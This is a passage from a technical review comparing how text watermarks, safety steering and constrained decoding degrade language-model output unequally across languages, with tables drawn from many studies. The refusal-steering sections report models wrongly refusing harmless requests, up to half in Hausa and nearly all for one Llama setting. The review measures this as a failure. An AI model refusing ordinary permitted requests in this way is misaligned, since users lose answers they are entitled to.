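A small experiment with a larger model suggests that the tokenizer is not the only cause. Nemecek and colleagues repeated the base-model tests of three watermarks on Qwen2.5-72B, which has the same tokenizer, and therefore the same fertility in every language, as the 7-billion-parameter version. Average MAUVE rose from 0.889 to 0.922 for KGW, from 0.850 to 0.902 for XSIR and from 0.183 to 0.386 for SynthID-Text.

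The researchers treat the jump for SynthID-Text as a warning against explaining quality by fertility alone, but it is weak evidence for that because fertility had not predicted the SynthID-Text results before the jump either. The KGW result is more relevant. The average distance from a perfect score shrank by about 30% with no change in tokenization, so the quality of the model must matter as well. These are averages over all languages, so they don't show whether Hindi caught up with the other languages.

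The audit provides much less evidence about entropy. The surprisal of the unwatermarked text significantly predicted quality in only 3 of 36 analyses, compared with 15 for fertility. However, that surprisal was calculated from the finished text with a separate model, XGLM-7.5B, so it is a poor guide to the per-token entropy of the model that generated the text. The hypothesis that differences in per-token entropy cause unequal damage is therefore still untested.

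### Smaller comparisons

Several smaller experiments have used other measures of quality to compare languages. In *Uncovering the Hidden Threat of Text Watermarking from Users with Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Al Ghanim, Xue and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to compare watermarked and unwatermarked texts in English, Arabic, Chinese and Indonesian, with 500 generations per test. They had tried perplexity first but found it worked poorly across languages.

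Their main score counts a tie as a success for the watermark. This favours the other languages over English, because the judge declared a tie in at most 12% of English comparisons but in 24% to 27% of Chinese ones. A tie may mean that the two texts are equally good, or that the judge can't tell which is better. The table gives the published score and the share of wins excluding ties, both in per cent. A share of 50 would mean no preference. EXP is the exponential sampling scheme that Aaronson proposed.

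| Watermark | Score | English | Arabic | Chinese | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | Wins and ties | 47 | 56 | 57 | 47 |
| KGW | Wins without ties | 44 | 48 | 42 | 35 |
| Unigram | Wins and ties | 46 | 49 | 51 | 41 |
| Unigram | Wins without ties | 41 | 42 | 33 | 31 |
| XSIR | Wins and ties | 34 | 26 | 35 | 28 |
| XSIR | Wins without ties | 25 | 21 | 14 | 18 |
| EXP | Wins and ties | 14 | 25 | 31 | 26 |
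| EXP | Wins without ties | 10 | 16 | 9 | 17 |

Chinese has the highest published score for all four watermarks, but it falls below English for all four when ties are excluded. Indonesian does worse than English for every watermark except EXP, and Arabic does slightly better for every one except XSIR. The differences between languages are mostly smaller than those between watermarks.

No single model wrote all four languages, which also weakens these comparisons. Al Ghanim and colleagues used Jais for Arabic, Sailor2 for Chinese and Indonesian, and both for English. A difference between Arabic and Indonesian could therefore come from the models. The judge's comments also mentioned mixed scripts and unknown symbols, so some of the lost quality may be the same drift into other languages that appeared in the audit.

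They also measured repetition with Self-BLEU, which compares each sentence of a text with the others and is higher when the text is more repetitive. KGW hardly changed it in any language. EXP raised it from 0.17 to 0.19 in English, from 0.12 to 0.20 in Arabic, from 0.04 to 0.13 in Chinese and from 0.10 to 0.21 in Indonesian. EXP makes the same random choice whenever its four-token seed recurs, so the larger increases outside English would be expected if the same groups of tokens recur more often in languages whose words are split into more tokens. The different models prevent a firm conclusion here too.

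Al Ghanim and colleagues also combined Self-BLEU with the judge's coherence ratings into a single score, where higher is worse. By this measure, EXP harmed English slightly more than the other languages, raising the score by 0.28 in English and by 0.21 to 0.24 in the others. The English text was the most coherent to begin with, so its coherence had more room to fall.

Multiple-choice tests show no consistent pattern. *Entropy-Guided Watermarking for LLMs* (Cai, Ding and Tao, 2025) measured how much MMLU accuracy each of four small models lost with a distortion-free watermark based on inverse transform sampling. The table gives each loss as a percentage of the model's original accuracy.

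| Model | English | Italian | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.2 | 0.0 | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| OPT 1.3B | 5.2 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemma 2B | 4.5 | 8.6 | 3.3 | 12.2 |
| Phi 2B | 4.8 | 9.6 | 11.7 | 3.1 |

As in the audit, English never had the largest loss, but German lost less than English on three of the four models. Small changes can also look large when they are given as percentages of a low original accuracy.

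In one experiment, watermarking lowered scores more for Romanian translations than for English summaries when each task had its own measure, but not when both used the same one. *BiMark* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested watermarks on English summaries and on translations from English into Romanian. With a green-list bias of 2, the overlap of the summaries with reference texts (ROUGE-1) fell from 38.32 to 36.99, or 3.5%. The BLEU score of the translations fell from 21.93 to 19.63, or 10.5%, about three times as much. BERTScore, which was calculated for both tasks, fell by 4.0% for the English summaries and 3.6% for the Romanian translations. The two tasks also used different models, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of language by any measure. *EntroBench* (Qin, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found that the trade-off between detection and quality varies with the task and its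 entropy, which is another reason not to compare summaries with translations.

*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) used the same task in four languages. Llama 3.1 8B rephrased Wikipedia paragraphs in English, Spanish, French and Russian while adding a watermark. A strong watermark reduced the similarity in meaning between the original and rephrased text more in the other three languages than in English. The researchers suggest that the model is harder to influence in languages with less training data, but warn that their measure of similarity may work better in English. They compared outputs of 400 to 600 tokens in every language, so the detector had a similar amount of evidence in each, though the amount of content could differ.

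### Why did two distortion-free watermarks do worst?

The poor results for SynthID-Text and EXPEdit are the strangest part of the audit. As Nemecek and colleagues point out, the methods' guarantee covers the next token on average, not the scores of a finite set of texts. But this can't be the whole explanation, because DIP has the same kind of guarantee and got the best MAUVE scores in the base models.

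The size of the effect is also suspicious. In the base models, the perplexity score averaged about 0.3 for SynthID-Text, so perplexity changed by a factor of more than three. If the guarantee holds for whole texts, average log-perplexity across keys should be the same with and without the watermark. A change this large suggests that the guarantee did not hold or that the two sets of texts differed in something besides the watermark.

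Repeated contexts can degrade watermarked text by sending the model into a loop, unless the system masks them. Implementations of this masking differ. According to *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), a widely used version of SynthID-Text starts with an empty record of contexts, so it treats a phrase copied from the prompt as new. The audit does not state how many tournament rounds it used or whether it masked repeated contexts. Its perplexity score can't distinguish repetitive text from incoherent text.

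A mismatch in sampling settings is another possible cause. The experiments of Cai and colleagues provide limited evidence for this. In their main comparison, inverse transform sampling reduced Llama 3.2's accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, by 94.7%. In a separate test, they replaced top-p sampling, which discards unlikely tokens, with plain sampling for the unwatermarked text. The watermarked text then scored 13.1 and the unwatermarked text 13.5. Most of the apparent damage may therefore have come from allowing unlikely tokens rather than from the secret random numbers. However, the two tests are not directly comparable, because the second ran the sampler inside a new scheme that leaves the beginning of each text unwatermarked.

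A similar mismatch could have affected the audit if the code for SynthID-Text or EXPEdit did not apply the same temperature as the code for ordinary text. The effect would be largest in languages where the model's predictions are least certain, so it could be mistaken for the watermark affecting some languages more than others. Nemecek and colleagues have published their code, so others can check this. A conclusive test would be to generate a second set of unwatermarked texts with the watermarking code, using truly random numbers in place of the secret ones.

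Other experiments with distortion-free watermarks found little or no damage. In the translation test by Feng and colleagues, SynthID-Text scored 22.11 BLEU and exponential sampling 22.14, both slightly above the 21.93 for unwatermarked text. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) compared the effect of SynthID-Text with the difference between two unwatermarked runs. On computer code, the watermark lowered quality by at most three points on one model and had no effect on the other, though all the prompts were in English. Park and colleagues tested a distortion-free watermark called LUNA in six languages and found that it shifted perplexity less than any of the eight main alternatives.

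The audit's results for SynthID-Text and EXPEdit therefore probably reflect how the researchers ran these watermarks more than the designs themselves. The results would still matter to anyone who uses the same code and settings, but they are poor evidence that distortion-free watermarks in general do more harm in Arabic or Turkish than in English.

### What users and raters noticed

The largest test of a watermark on real users was the live Gemini experiment of 2024. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text made no significant difference to users' ratings. Users rated responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024).

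This result conflicts with the audit less than it first appears to. Gemini answers requests, so the closest comparison is with the instruction-tuned models, and SynthID-Text left the output of instruction-tuned Gemma almost unchanged in all eleven languages. The base-model results come from a situation that few chatbot users encounter.

The Gemini test's main result combines all languages, so it can't rule out a larger loss of quality in some of them. Suppose one language makes up 1% of responses, and the watermark increases thumbs-down ratings by half in that language alone. If users of every language normally give such ratings equally often, the overall number would rise by only 0.5%. Google could check for such an effect by splitting the ratings by language, provided it had enough rated responses in each.

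The best published evidence from human raters in several languages comes from Meta's TextSeal, a watermark that uses exponential sampling and switches randomly between two secret keys to reduce repetition. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) collected 6,000 comparisons between watermarked and unwatermarked texts in five languages and found no perceptible difference in quality. A combined result could still hide a loss in one language. Turkish, Arabic and Hindi seem worth checking first because they came last most often in the audit.

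The result covers only one watermark, and its developers ran the tests. In their main experiments they did not mask repeated contexts, because contexts of three or more tokens rarely recur. Such contexts may recur more often in a language where three tokens do not complete a word. The number of comparisons also limits how small a difference between languages the study could detect. If each language had 1,200 of the 6,000 comparisons and there were no ties, the share of raters who prefer unwatermarked text would have to differ by about 4 percentage points between two languages to be distinguishable from chance.

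## Steering a model towards safe output in different languages

Unlike watermarking, which uses random green lists, steering towards safe output requires knowledge of the language, because the system has to detect what is toxic or dangerous in Hindi or Yoruba before it can push the model away from it. Expert steering gets this knowledge from two helper models, and activation steering gets it from a direction inside the main model. Either source can be much worse in some languages than in English, so steering can affect languages unequally even if their entropy and token counts are the same.

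### How weak helper models add noise

Expert steering combines the logits of the main model (z), the expert (z⁺) and the anti-expert (z⁻):

new logits = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻),

where α is the strength. Only disagreements between the helpers have any effect. In the new-neighbour example, the helpers disagreed about "stupid" alone, to which the anti-expert gave a logit 2 units higher. At α = 2, the main model's logit for "stupid" falls by 4 and its probability drops from 7% to 0.1%. "Kind" rises slightly, from 53% to 57%.

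Now suppose the helpers model the language poorly. Their logits for harmless words will then contain errors, which will often differ between the two. If the expert gives "kind" a logit 1 unit lower than the anti-expert does, steering lowers the main model's logit for "kind" by 2, and its probability drops from 57% to 15%. This doesn't make the text any safer. Subtracting one helper's logits from the other's normally cancels what the two have in common, such as their knowledge of grammar. But it can't cancel their independent errors, which α then multiplies.

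A wrong word ending does more harm than a different adjective. For example, if the piece "tal" has a probability of 99% after "hospi" and the only alternative is wrong, a random disagreement of 1 unit at α = 2 would raise the average error rate from 1% to about 3.5%. This disagreement changes the gap between the two pieces by as much as a green-list watermark with δ = 2.

DExperts prevents this error by discarding unlikely tokens before it applies the helpers. With a top-p threshold of 0.9, only the token with 99% probability remains. The filter helps less when the main model is unsure. If the correct ending has a probability of 80% and one wrong ending has 15%, both remain, and rescaling raises them to 84% and 16%. The same random disagreement then raises the average chance of the wrong ending from 16% to 30%. The main model and the helpers will usually be weak in the same languages, and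 the risk is greatest in those languages.

Weak helpers can also fail to suppress harmful text. If neither helper has learned a Tamil slur, they will give it similar logits, and steering will hardly change its probability. The Tamil output would then stay as fluent as before, but readers would not be protected from the slur.

*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* says that good experts are scarce because training data is lacking, and that building a separate one for every low-resource language is impractical. The difference between experts can also capture strong emotion or mentions of identity as well as toxicity. The survey warns that detoxification may push low-resource languages towards generic, formal or English-like text. This is plausible, but the survey gives no measurements of it.

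### Detoxification in nine languages

Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *From One to Many*, compared two versions of expert steering, DExperts and Goodtriever, in English, Italian, French, Portuguese, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Korean. They used mGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter multilingual model that is far less capable than current ones. DExperts uses helper models trained on toxic and non-toxic comments. Goodtriever uses the same formula but replaces the helpers with two searchable stores of comments. At each step, it finds the stored passages most similar to the text so far and uses the words that followed them to calculate next-token probabilities.

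The model wrote 25 continuations of each of 600 translated prompts, and an automatic classifier scored their toxicity. The main measure, expected maximum toxicity, is the score of the most toxic continuation for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Raw scores are not comparable between languages. When the researchers translated 50 toxic English sentences into Portuguese, the classifier rated 34 of the translations more toxic than the originals. They therefore reported the percentage reduction in toxicity within each language.

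With comments originally written in each of the six European languages, DExperts reduced toxicity by 28% on average, from 16% in Portuguese to 44% in Russian. Goodtriever reduced it by 38% on average, from 23% in Portuguese to 55% in Spanish. English had neither the largest nor the smallest reduction with either method.

The gap was wider for Arabic, Hindi and Korean, which have less training text. Goodtriever reduced toxicity by 31% and DExperts by only about 12% when the researchers used the same English comments translated into each language. When they translated different comments for each language, the DExperts figure rose to 43%, slightly better than in the high-resource languages. The earlier weakness therefore had more to do with the helpers' training data than with the languages themselves. Pozzobon and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned helpers can apply what they learn in one language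 to another, so more varied comments benefit every language.

The study's 10,000 non-toxic comments had the same content in each language but took 382,000 tokens in English, 475,000 in Korean and about 1.02 million in Hindi. Expert steering changes the logits at every token, so it would make 2.7 times as many interventions in the Hindi comments as in the English ones.

The results provide much less evidence about quality. The researchers measured perplexity and variety of wording, mainly to choose settings at which the two methods produced text of similar quality. They trained the DExperts helpers more gently than they might have, accepting slightly less detoxification to avoid a drop in quality. But they reported perplexity separately for only one language, Portuguese, in a chart showing the effect of more training text. Even figures for every language would have been hard to interpret,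 because the researchers calculated perplexity with mGPT itself, which makes it a poor measure of fluency in languages that mGPT handles badly.

### Adding a vector or setting a floor

Activation steering needs no helper models during generation. Its simplest form adds a vector to the model's activations h at a chosen layer:

new h = h + αv,

where v is a direction of length 1 and α is the size of the push. Researchers often find v by averaging the activations for two sets of examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and subtracting one average from the other. The projection of h onto v is a single number that shows how far the activations already lie in that direction. Adding αv raises the projection by α regardless of where it started.

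Activation capping changes the activations only when the projection is below a threshold τ:

new h = h + max(0, τ − h·v)v.

Despite its name, capping sets a minimum, τ, for the projection. If τ is 5, a projection of 7 does not change, one of 4 rises by 1, and one of −2 rises by 7. Capping therefore makes the largest changes in languages whose normal activations lie far below the threshold, even though it looks gentler than adding a fixed vector.

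Adding the same steering vector can also have unequal effects when activations differ in length. A vector of length 5, added at right angles, turns activations of length 20 by 14 degrees and activations of length 10 by 27 degrees. Models usually rescale activations before each layer uses them, so the change in direction matters more than the change in length.

*Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* found that strong steering made text incoherent, and attributed this to a mismatch in size between the steering signal and the model's representations. The experiments steered three small models towards positive or negative sentiment in 11 languages. In Gemma 3, the steering signal had a length of about 5,000, compared with about 2,000 for the model's Javanese representations. With the best settings for each language, 94% of English outputs were in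 the right language and had the intended sentiment, compared with 38% of Javanese and 27% of Sundanese outputs. The paper did not score fluency, so these numbers do not separate failed steering from broken text.

The mismatch may be smaller in other models. Yoo and colleagues measured the average length of activations at one layer of Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. It was lowest in Greek (123) and highest in Chinese (184). A vector of fixed length would therefore be about 1.5 times as large relative to the Greek activations as to the Chinese ones. That difference is enough to matter, but by itself it seems unlikely to make text collapse in one language and not the other.

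### Side effects in English and four other languages

The best direct comparison of quality loss comes from SteerScope, a set of tests that Yang, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026). They steered the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 towards general concepts rather than safe behaviour. The multilingual test used 50 concepts and prompts in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. GPT-4o mini gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for how clearly it expressed the concept, its relevance to the prompt and its fluency.

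The researchers subtracted each steered score from the unsteered model's score in the same language, so their results measure the quality lost to steering rather than existing differences between languages. On the smaller model, 13 methods worked well enough to compare. Of these, 11 reduced relevance more outside English than in English, and nine reduced fluency more. Four of the 13 rely on prompting or retraining. Of the nine that steer activations, seven reduced relevance more outside English and seven reduced fluency more. On the larger model, all 11 such methods reduced relevance more outside English, and nine reduced fluency more.

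The table shows the points lost by three activation methods and by simply requesting the concept in the prompt. DiffMean adds the difference between two average activations. HyperSteer uses a second network to create a vector from a written description. A-PSR learns a direction and adjusts its strength from token to token.

| Method and model size | Relevance, English | Relevance, other four | Fluency, English | Fluency, other four |
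|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, 2B | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Prompting, 9B | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR, 2B | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| A-PSR, 9B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| HyperSteer, 2B | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| HyperSteer, 9B | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| DiffMean, 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| DiffMean, 9B | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

On the smaller model, DiffMean reduced fluency more than twice as much outside English as in English, although it raised the concept score by 0.31 points in both cases. HyperSteer also reduced that model's fluency more outside English, while raising the concept score by 0.79 points in English and 0.80 elsewhere. A stronger steering effect therefore does not explain the extra loss of fluency in these cases.

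Whether steering damages fluency more in other languages than in English depends heavily on the method and model. DiffMean's fluency gap between English and the other languages shrank from 0.32 points on the smaller model to 0.06 on the larger one. A-PSR lost slightly less fluency in other languages than in English on both models, even though it expressed the concepts far more strongly than DiffMean did. The gaps in relevance were more persistent, and for DiffMean and HyperSteer they hardly changed with model size.

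Some loss of relevance is part of the task, because the models learned to bring in a concept even when it had nothing to do with the question. The task doesn't explain why the loss was larger outside English. That may be because Yang and colleagues chose a single strength for each method using English prompts and kept it for the other languages. A provider might well do the same, so the result is realistic, but it doesn't show that relevance would still fall more in the other languages at strengths chosen for them.

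The published figures average the four languages, so a severe loss in Korean with almost none in Spanish would look the same as a moderate loss in all four. All four have far more training text than Yoruba or Sinhala. GPT-4o mini may judge fluency less accurately outside English, but if it misses errors there, the gap would tend to look smaller than it is.

### An assistant direction for each language

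A steering vector computed from English examples may point the wrong way in another language. Yoo and colleagues tested this for the assistant axis, the direction from role-playing characters towards a model's usual helpful persona. They translated role-playing instructions and questions into 30 languages, had Qwen3-32B answer them, and calculated a separate axis for each language.

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The other languages' axes had an average cosine similarity of 0.743 to the English axis, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two independent English axes had a similarity of 0.969, and two independent Swahili axes had a similarity of 0.886, so random variation between runs explains only a small part of the difference between languages.

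By trigonometry, a push of 1 unit along the English axis would move the model 0.91 units along the Spanish axis and 0.41 units sideways. In Swahili, the same push would move it only 0.38 units along the Swahili axis and 0.93 units sideways. Moving it as far along the Swahili axis as along the Spanish one would take a push 2.4 times as strong, and the sideways movement would be 5.4 times as large as in Spanish. If sideways movement harms the text, steering would harm Swahili text much more than Spanish text for the same benefit. Nobody knows how much harm sideways movement does, and some of it may be harmless.

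The similarity averaged 0.846 for high-resource languages (those with a lot of text on the web), 0.777 for medium-resource ones and 0.577 for low-resource ones. Chinese was an exception, at 0.621. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B showed the same general trend, though it was weaker in Llama.

Tokenization may explain part of the pattern. Languages with more tokens per character had axes less similar to the English one (correlation −0.875). Yoo and colleagues average activations over all the tokens in an answer, and tokens that are fragments of words may carry little meaning individually, which could blur the axis. When they put tokens per character and a language's share of web pages in one statistical model, both still predicted similarity to the English axis, with effects of roughly equal size (−0.43 and 0.49). Only the share of web pages predicted the axis's length. The two factors are hard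 to separate with 30 languages, but resource level doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

The cap calibrated on English would change the model's ordinary state in all 30 other languages but not in English. Lu and colleagues set it at the 25th percentile of the projections in their English calibration data, so capping would also change about a quarter of those projections. Among the other languages, those with less training text have projections further below the cap (the correlation between the projection and a language's share of web pages is 0.831).

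Yoo and colleagues measured these positions without applying the cap, so unequal side effects are still a prediction. The larger corrections might make Tamil or Burmese answers worse, or they might improve them by bringing the model closer to its usual assistant behavior. Comparing capped and uncapped answers to ordinary questions in several languages would show which happens.

### Refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones

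Several studies in 2026 used activation steering to make models refuse harmful requests in low-resource languages. The most obvious loss of quality here is over-refusal, when the model refuses a harmless request. Even a fluent refusal gives the user no useful answer.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found that without steering, three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones. They then averaged activations from ten high-resource languages to find a direction separating harmful from harmless requests. The same direction also separated them fairly well in low-resource languages, but the harmful requests had lower projections onto it and often didn't trigger a refusal, so the models needed more steering to make up the difference.

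Pushing the model in that direction on every request would risk making it refuse harmless ones too, so Aziz and colleagues used gated steering. A small classifier reads the activations for each request, and the system pushes the model towards refusal only if the classifier labels the request harmful. For harmless requests, the system pushes the other way to prevent wrongful refusals. They trained the classifier on the ten high-resource languages plus 64 examples in the target language.

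Across the three models and six low-resource languages, gated steering raised the refusal rate for harmful requests to 67.2%. The refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 9.8% to 12.7%. The table gives the rate for harmless requests, in per cent, before and after steering.

| Language | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 9.0 → 10.4 | 1.0 → 3.6 | 0.8 → 1.4 |
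| Amharic | 5.4 → 10.4 | 14.4 → 16.4 | 7.0 → 8.4 |
| Burmese | 8.4 → 10.8 | 3.8 → 5.8 | 8.0 → 7.2 |
| Khmer | 7.0 → 15.6 | 5.4 → 8.2 | 5.2 → 4.8 |
| Sinhala | 11.6 → 25.6 | 5.8 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 8.0 |
| Yoruba | 39.8 → 48.6 | 30.4 → 25.6 | 9.8 → 9.2 |

Steering raised Qwen's refusal rate on harmless requests by 14 percentage points in Sinhala and 1.4 points in Swahili. With 500 harmless requests per language, a change of one or two points could easily be chance, but a change of 14 could not. After steering, all three models wrongly refused harmless requests most often in Yoruba. However, most of that gap existed before steering, and steering reduced it on Gemma.

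The larger rise in wrongful refusals in Sinhala did not come with a larger gain in safety. On Qwen, steering raised refusals of harmful requests by about 33 points in Sinhala and 34 in Swahili. In Khmer, it raised them by 43 points, while wrongful refusals rose by 8.6 points, compared with 14 in Sinhala.

Other steering methods produced much larger inequalities between languages. Aziz and colleagues adapted an earlier method, AdaSteer, using the same training examples. On Gemma, it raised wrongful refusals from 1.0% to 9.4% in Swahili and from 14.4% to 72.4% in Amharic, yet the model refused fewer harmful requests in both languages.

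To check general ability, the researchers tested the models on a multilingual version of MMLU in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba. Gated steering raised average scores by 0.0 to 0.6 points. They take this as evidence that steering preserved the models' usefulness, but most scores were too close to the 25% expected from guessing for the test to detect much harm. Qwen and Gemma scored between 23% and 29% without steering. Llama's Swahili score is better evidence because it was further above chance and barely changed, from 34.5% to 34.4%. The gate also shouldn't push the models towards refusal on most exam questions, so the test provides little evidence about the quality of answers when the gate makes a mistake.

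The main tests of gated steering did not include English or any other high-resource language. They show that quality loss differs among low-resource languages, but not whether those languages lose more quality than English does.

### The same safety gain at different costs

*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* reports a simpler method without a gate. It finds a refusal direction from English requests and sets a floor on activations along it, using the same rule as activation capping. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B at the highest floor tested. The last column gives the KL divergence from the unsteered model's probabilities.

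| Language | Change in harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | +51 points | 50% | 0.49 |
| Igala | +49 points | 6% | 0.28 |
| Igbo | +38 points | 10% | 0.19 |
| Yoruba | +35 points | 24% | 0.24 |
| Swahili | +11 points | 12% | 0.27 |
| Arabic | −10 points | 0% | 0.14 |

Steering improved safety by almost the same amount in Hausa and Igala, but the model refused 25 of 50 harmless requests in Hausa and only 3 of 50 in Igala. This is one of the clearest signs that steering can lower quality more in some languages than in others, even when it is equally effective. The abstract gives the wrongful refusal rate on Qwen as below 8%, but at this setting that is true for Igala and not for Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo or Swahili. The model wrongly refused no requests in Arabic, but steering made it less safe in that language.

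The refusals should be interpreted with some caution, because a manual check of outputs showed that many apparent refusals by the smaller models were really statements that the model was unsure of the language. Such a reply to a harmful request counts as a safety success, even though the model may not have detected any danger. If the request is harmless, the reply is as useless as a real refusal.

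The paper reports that steering lowers MMLU accuracy by less than 0.35 percentage points, but it gives only one score per model and names no language, so the test was probably in English only. The figure is also wrong for Mistral 7B, which lost 0.98 points. Mistral and Qwen were steered more weakly on MMLU than in the settings that gave the best refusal results. For Mistral, the floor was 2 on MMLU and 25 in the refusal tests.

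A multiple-choice score can't replace a count of wrongful refusals. With a floor of 2, Llama 3 8B's MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.28 points, but the model refused every harmless request in Igala. Its rate of wrongful refusals was nearly equal across the six languages. At the setting that added the most refusals of harmful requests in each language, it refused between 96% and 100% of harmless ones. A gentler version of the method changed the probabilities much less, but the study did not record wrongful refusals for it.

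Steering with an English direction may also leave some languages poorly protected. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added an English refusal direction to Qwen2.5 14B. The share of harmful requests that the model complied with fell from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Although the share fell by more percentage points in Bashkir and Tajik, the model still complied with more than two in five harmful requests in those languages. To make the model as safe in Bashkir as in Belarusian, a provider would have to find a better direction or steer harder, which would probably cause more wrongful refusals.

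Ivanova also measured how well the model's activations separated harmful from harmless requests. On a scale where 1 means completely distinct groups and 0 means overlapping ones, English scored 0.36, Belarusian 0.17, Tajik 0.07 and Bashkir 0.05. When the two groups overlap this much, steering the model to refuse harmful requests is likely to affect harmless ones too.

Aziz and colleagues found much better separation between harmful and harmless requests in their low-resource languages, but they measured it along a single direction instead of across all the activations. Two groups can differ along one direction even if they overlap along most others. That difference may be enough for a gate to tell them apart, but steering without a gate shifts both groups by whatever amount the rule prescribes. The side effects then depend on how close a language's harmless requests already were to triggering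 a refusal, which can't be inferred from its per-token entropy or fertility.

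## Blocking and forcing tokens in different scripts

Constrained decoding requires only a rule about which tokens are allowed, whereas steering requires a model that can recognise harm in each language. The rule can still affect languages differently, because a token can be a whole word in English but only two of the three bytes that encode a letter in Hindi.

*JSONSchemaBench* describes constrained decoding as the dominant technology for enforcing machine-readable formats. Developers also use it to keep banned words out of a text and to restrict a model to one language or script.

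### How a ban distorts what remains

Rescaling after a ban divides each allowed token's probability by the allowed tokens' total probability, Z, so the KL divergence for the step is −ln Z. Banning "stupid" in the new-neighbour example leaves a total of 93%, so the divergence is 0.07 nats, less than a quarter of what a green-list watermark causes at an open choice. If the banned tokens had held 95% of the probability, the divergence would be 3 nats.

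The rule also introduces a bias over several steps, because the system doesn't look ahead. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends products related to soccer shoes but may name only those on a list. The table compares the output of constrained decoding with what the model would produce if its probabilities for the listed products were scaled up to total 100%.

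| Product | On the list | Model's own probability | Scaled up | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soccer shoes | no | 54.0% | 0% | 0% |
| used soccer shoes | yes | 32.4% | 76.4% | 36.0% |
| soccer gloves | yes | 6.0% | 14.2% | 60.0% |
| used shirts | yes | 4.0% | 9.4% | 4.0% |
| used soccer gloves | no | 3.6% | 0% | 0% |

The model begins with "soccer" 60% of the time, and "shoes" would nearly always come next. But "shoes" is forbidden at that step, leaving only "gloves", which had a probability of 10%. The model therefore recommends gloves in most cases, although it originally assigned "used shoes" more than five times the probability of "soccer gloves".

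Ye and colleagues prove how large this distortion can get. Let b be the total probability that the model gives to forbidden texts. For any value of b, there are cases in which the KL divergence between the last two columns is at least proportional to ln(1/(1 − b)). Ye and colleagues call the bias universal, but their theorem shows only that such cases exist. The divergence also can't exceed ln(1/(1 − b)), because constrained decoding never makes a permitted text less likely than it was, while scaling up multiplies its probability by 1/(1 − b). A text's scaled-up probability is therefore at most 1/(1 − b) times its constrained one. The constrained probability can exceed the scaled-up one by a larger factor, as it does for soccer gloves. In the example, b is 57.6%, which gives a ceiling of 0.86 nats, and the actual divergence is 0.45. If b were 1%, the ceiling would be 0.01 nats.

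Ye and colleagues propose a method that removes the bias but requires extra computation. It generates a candidate under the constraint, then accepts it with a probability equal to the product of the totals Z at each step. It would accept "soccer gloves" 10% of the time, "used soccer shoes" 90% of the time and "used shirts" always. This restores the correct proportions and takes an average of 2.4 attempts per accepted candidate.

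Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that with the same prompt, expected format and reasoning, a constraint that permits the correct answer can't make it less likely. This looks like the opposite of the earlier result, but both are right, because no listed product in the table became less likely and only the balance between them changed. Their proof also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as an error. In the earlier example of a field that accepts only digits, "89,000" would already be wrong, so under that definition the constraint adds no error when it turns the answer into 890000, although a human reader would accept the first number and not the second.

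The same rule can permit the right answer in one language but not in another. A name field that accepts only the letters A to Z turns "José" into "Jose" and cannot accept a name written in Hindi.

### Banned words made of shared pieces

A byte-level tokenizer can split a single letter outside the basic English set into several tokens. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of अग्निमीळे, the opening of the Rigveda ("I praise Agni"), whose nine characters become 12 tokens in OpenAI's cl100k_base tokenizer. The letter अ consists of the bytes E0 A4 85, which the tokenizer splits into one token for E0 A4 and another for 85. It splits ग and ळ the same way, so all three letters start with the same token, which has no meaning by itself.

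Suppose a developer wants to ban a word that starts with ग. There are several ways to do it with this tokenizer, and each has a drawback:

- Banning the first token, E0 A4, would also block अ, ळ and many other letters. Those two bytes begin every basic Devanagari consonant, so the ban would affect any consonant for which the tokenizer has no larger token.
- Banning a later token can affect other languages. The byte 85 that completes अ is also the last byte of the Bengali letter অ and the Tamil letter அ.
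- Banning the exact sequence of tokens would spare other words but could miss the banned one. In the Rigveda example, the first two bytes of न share a token with the mark before it. A letter may therefore have different tokens at the start of a word and in the middle of a compound.

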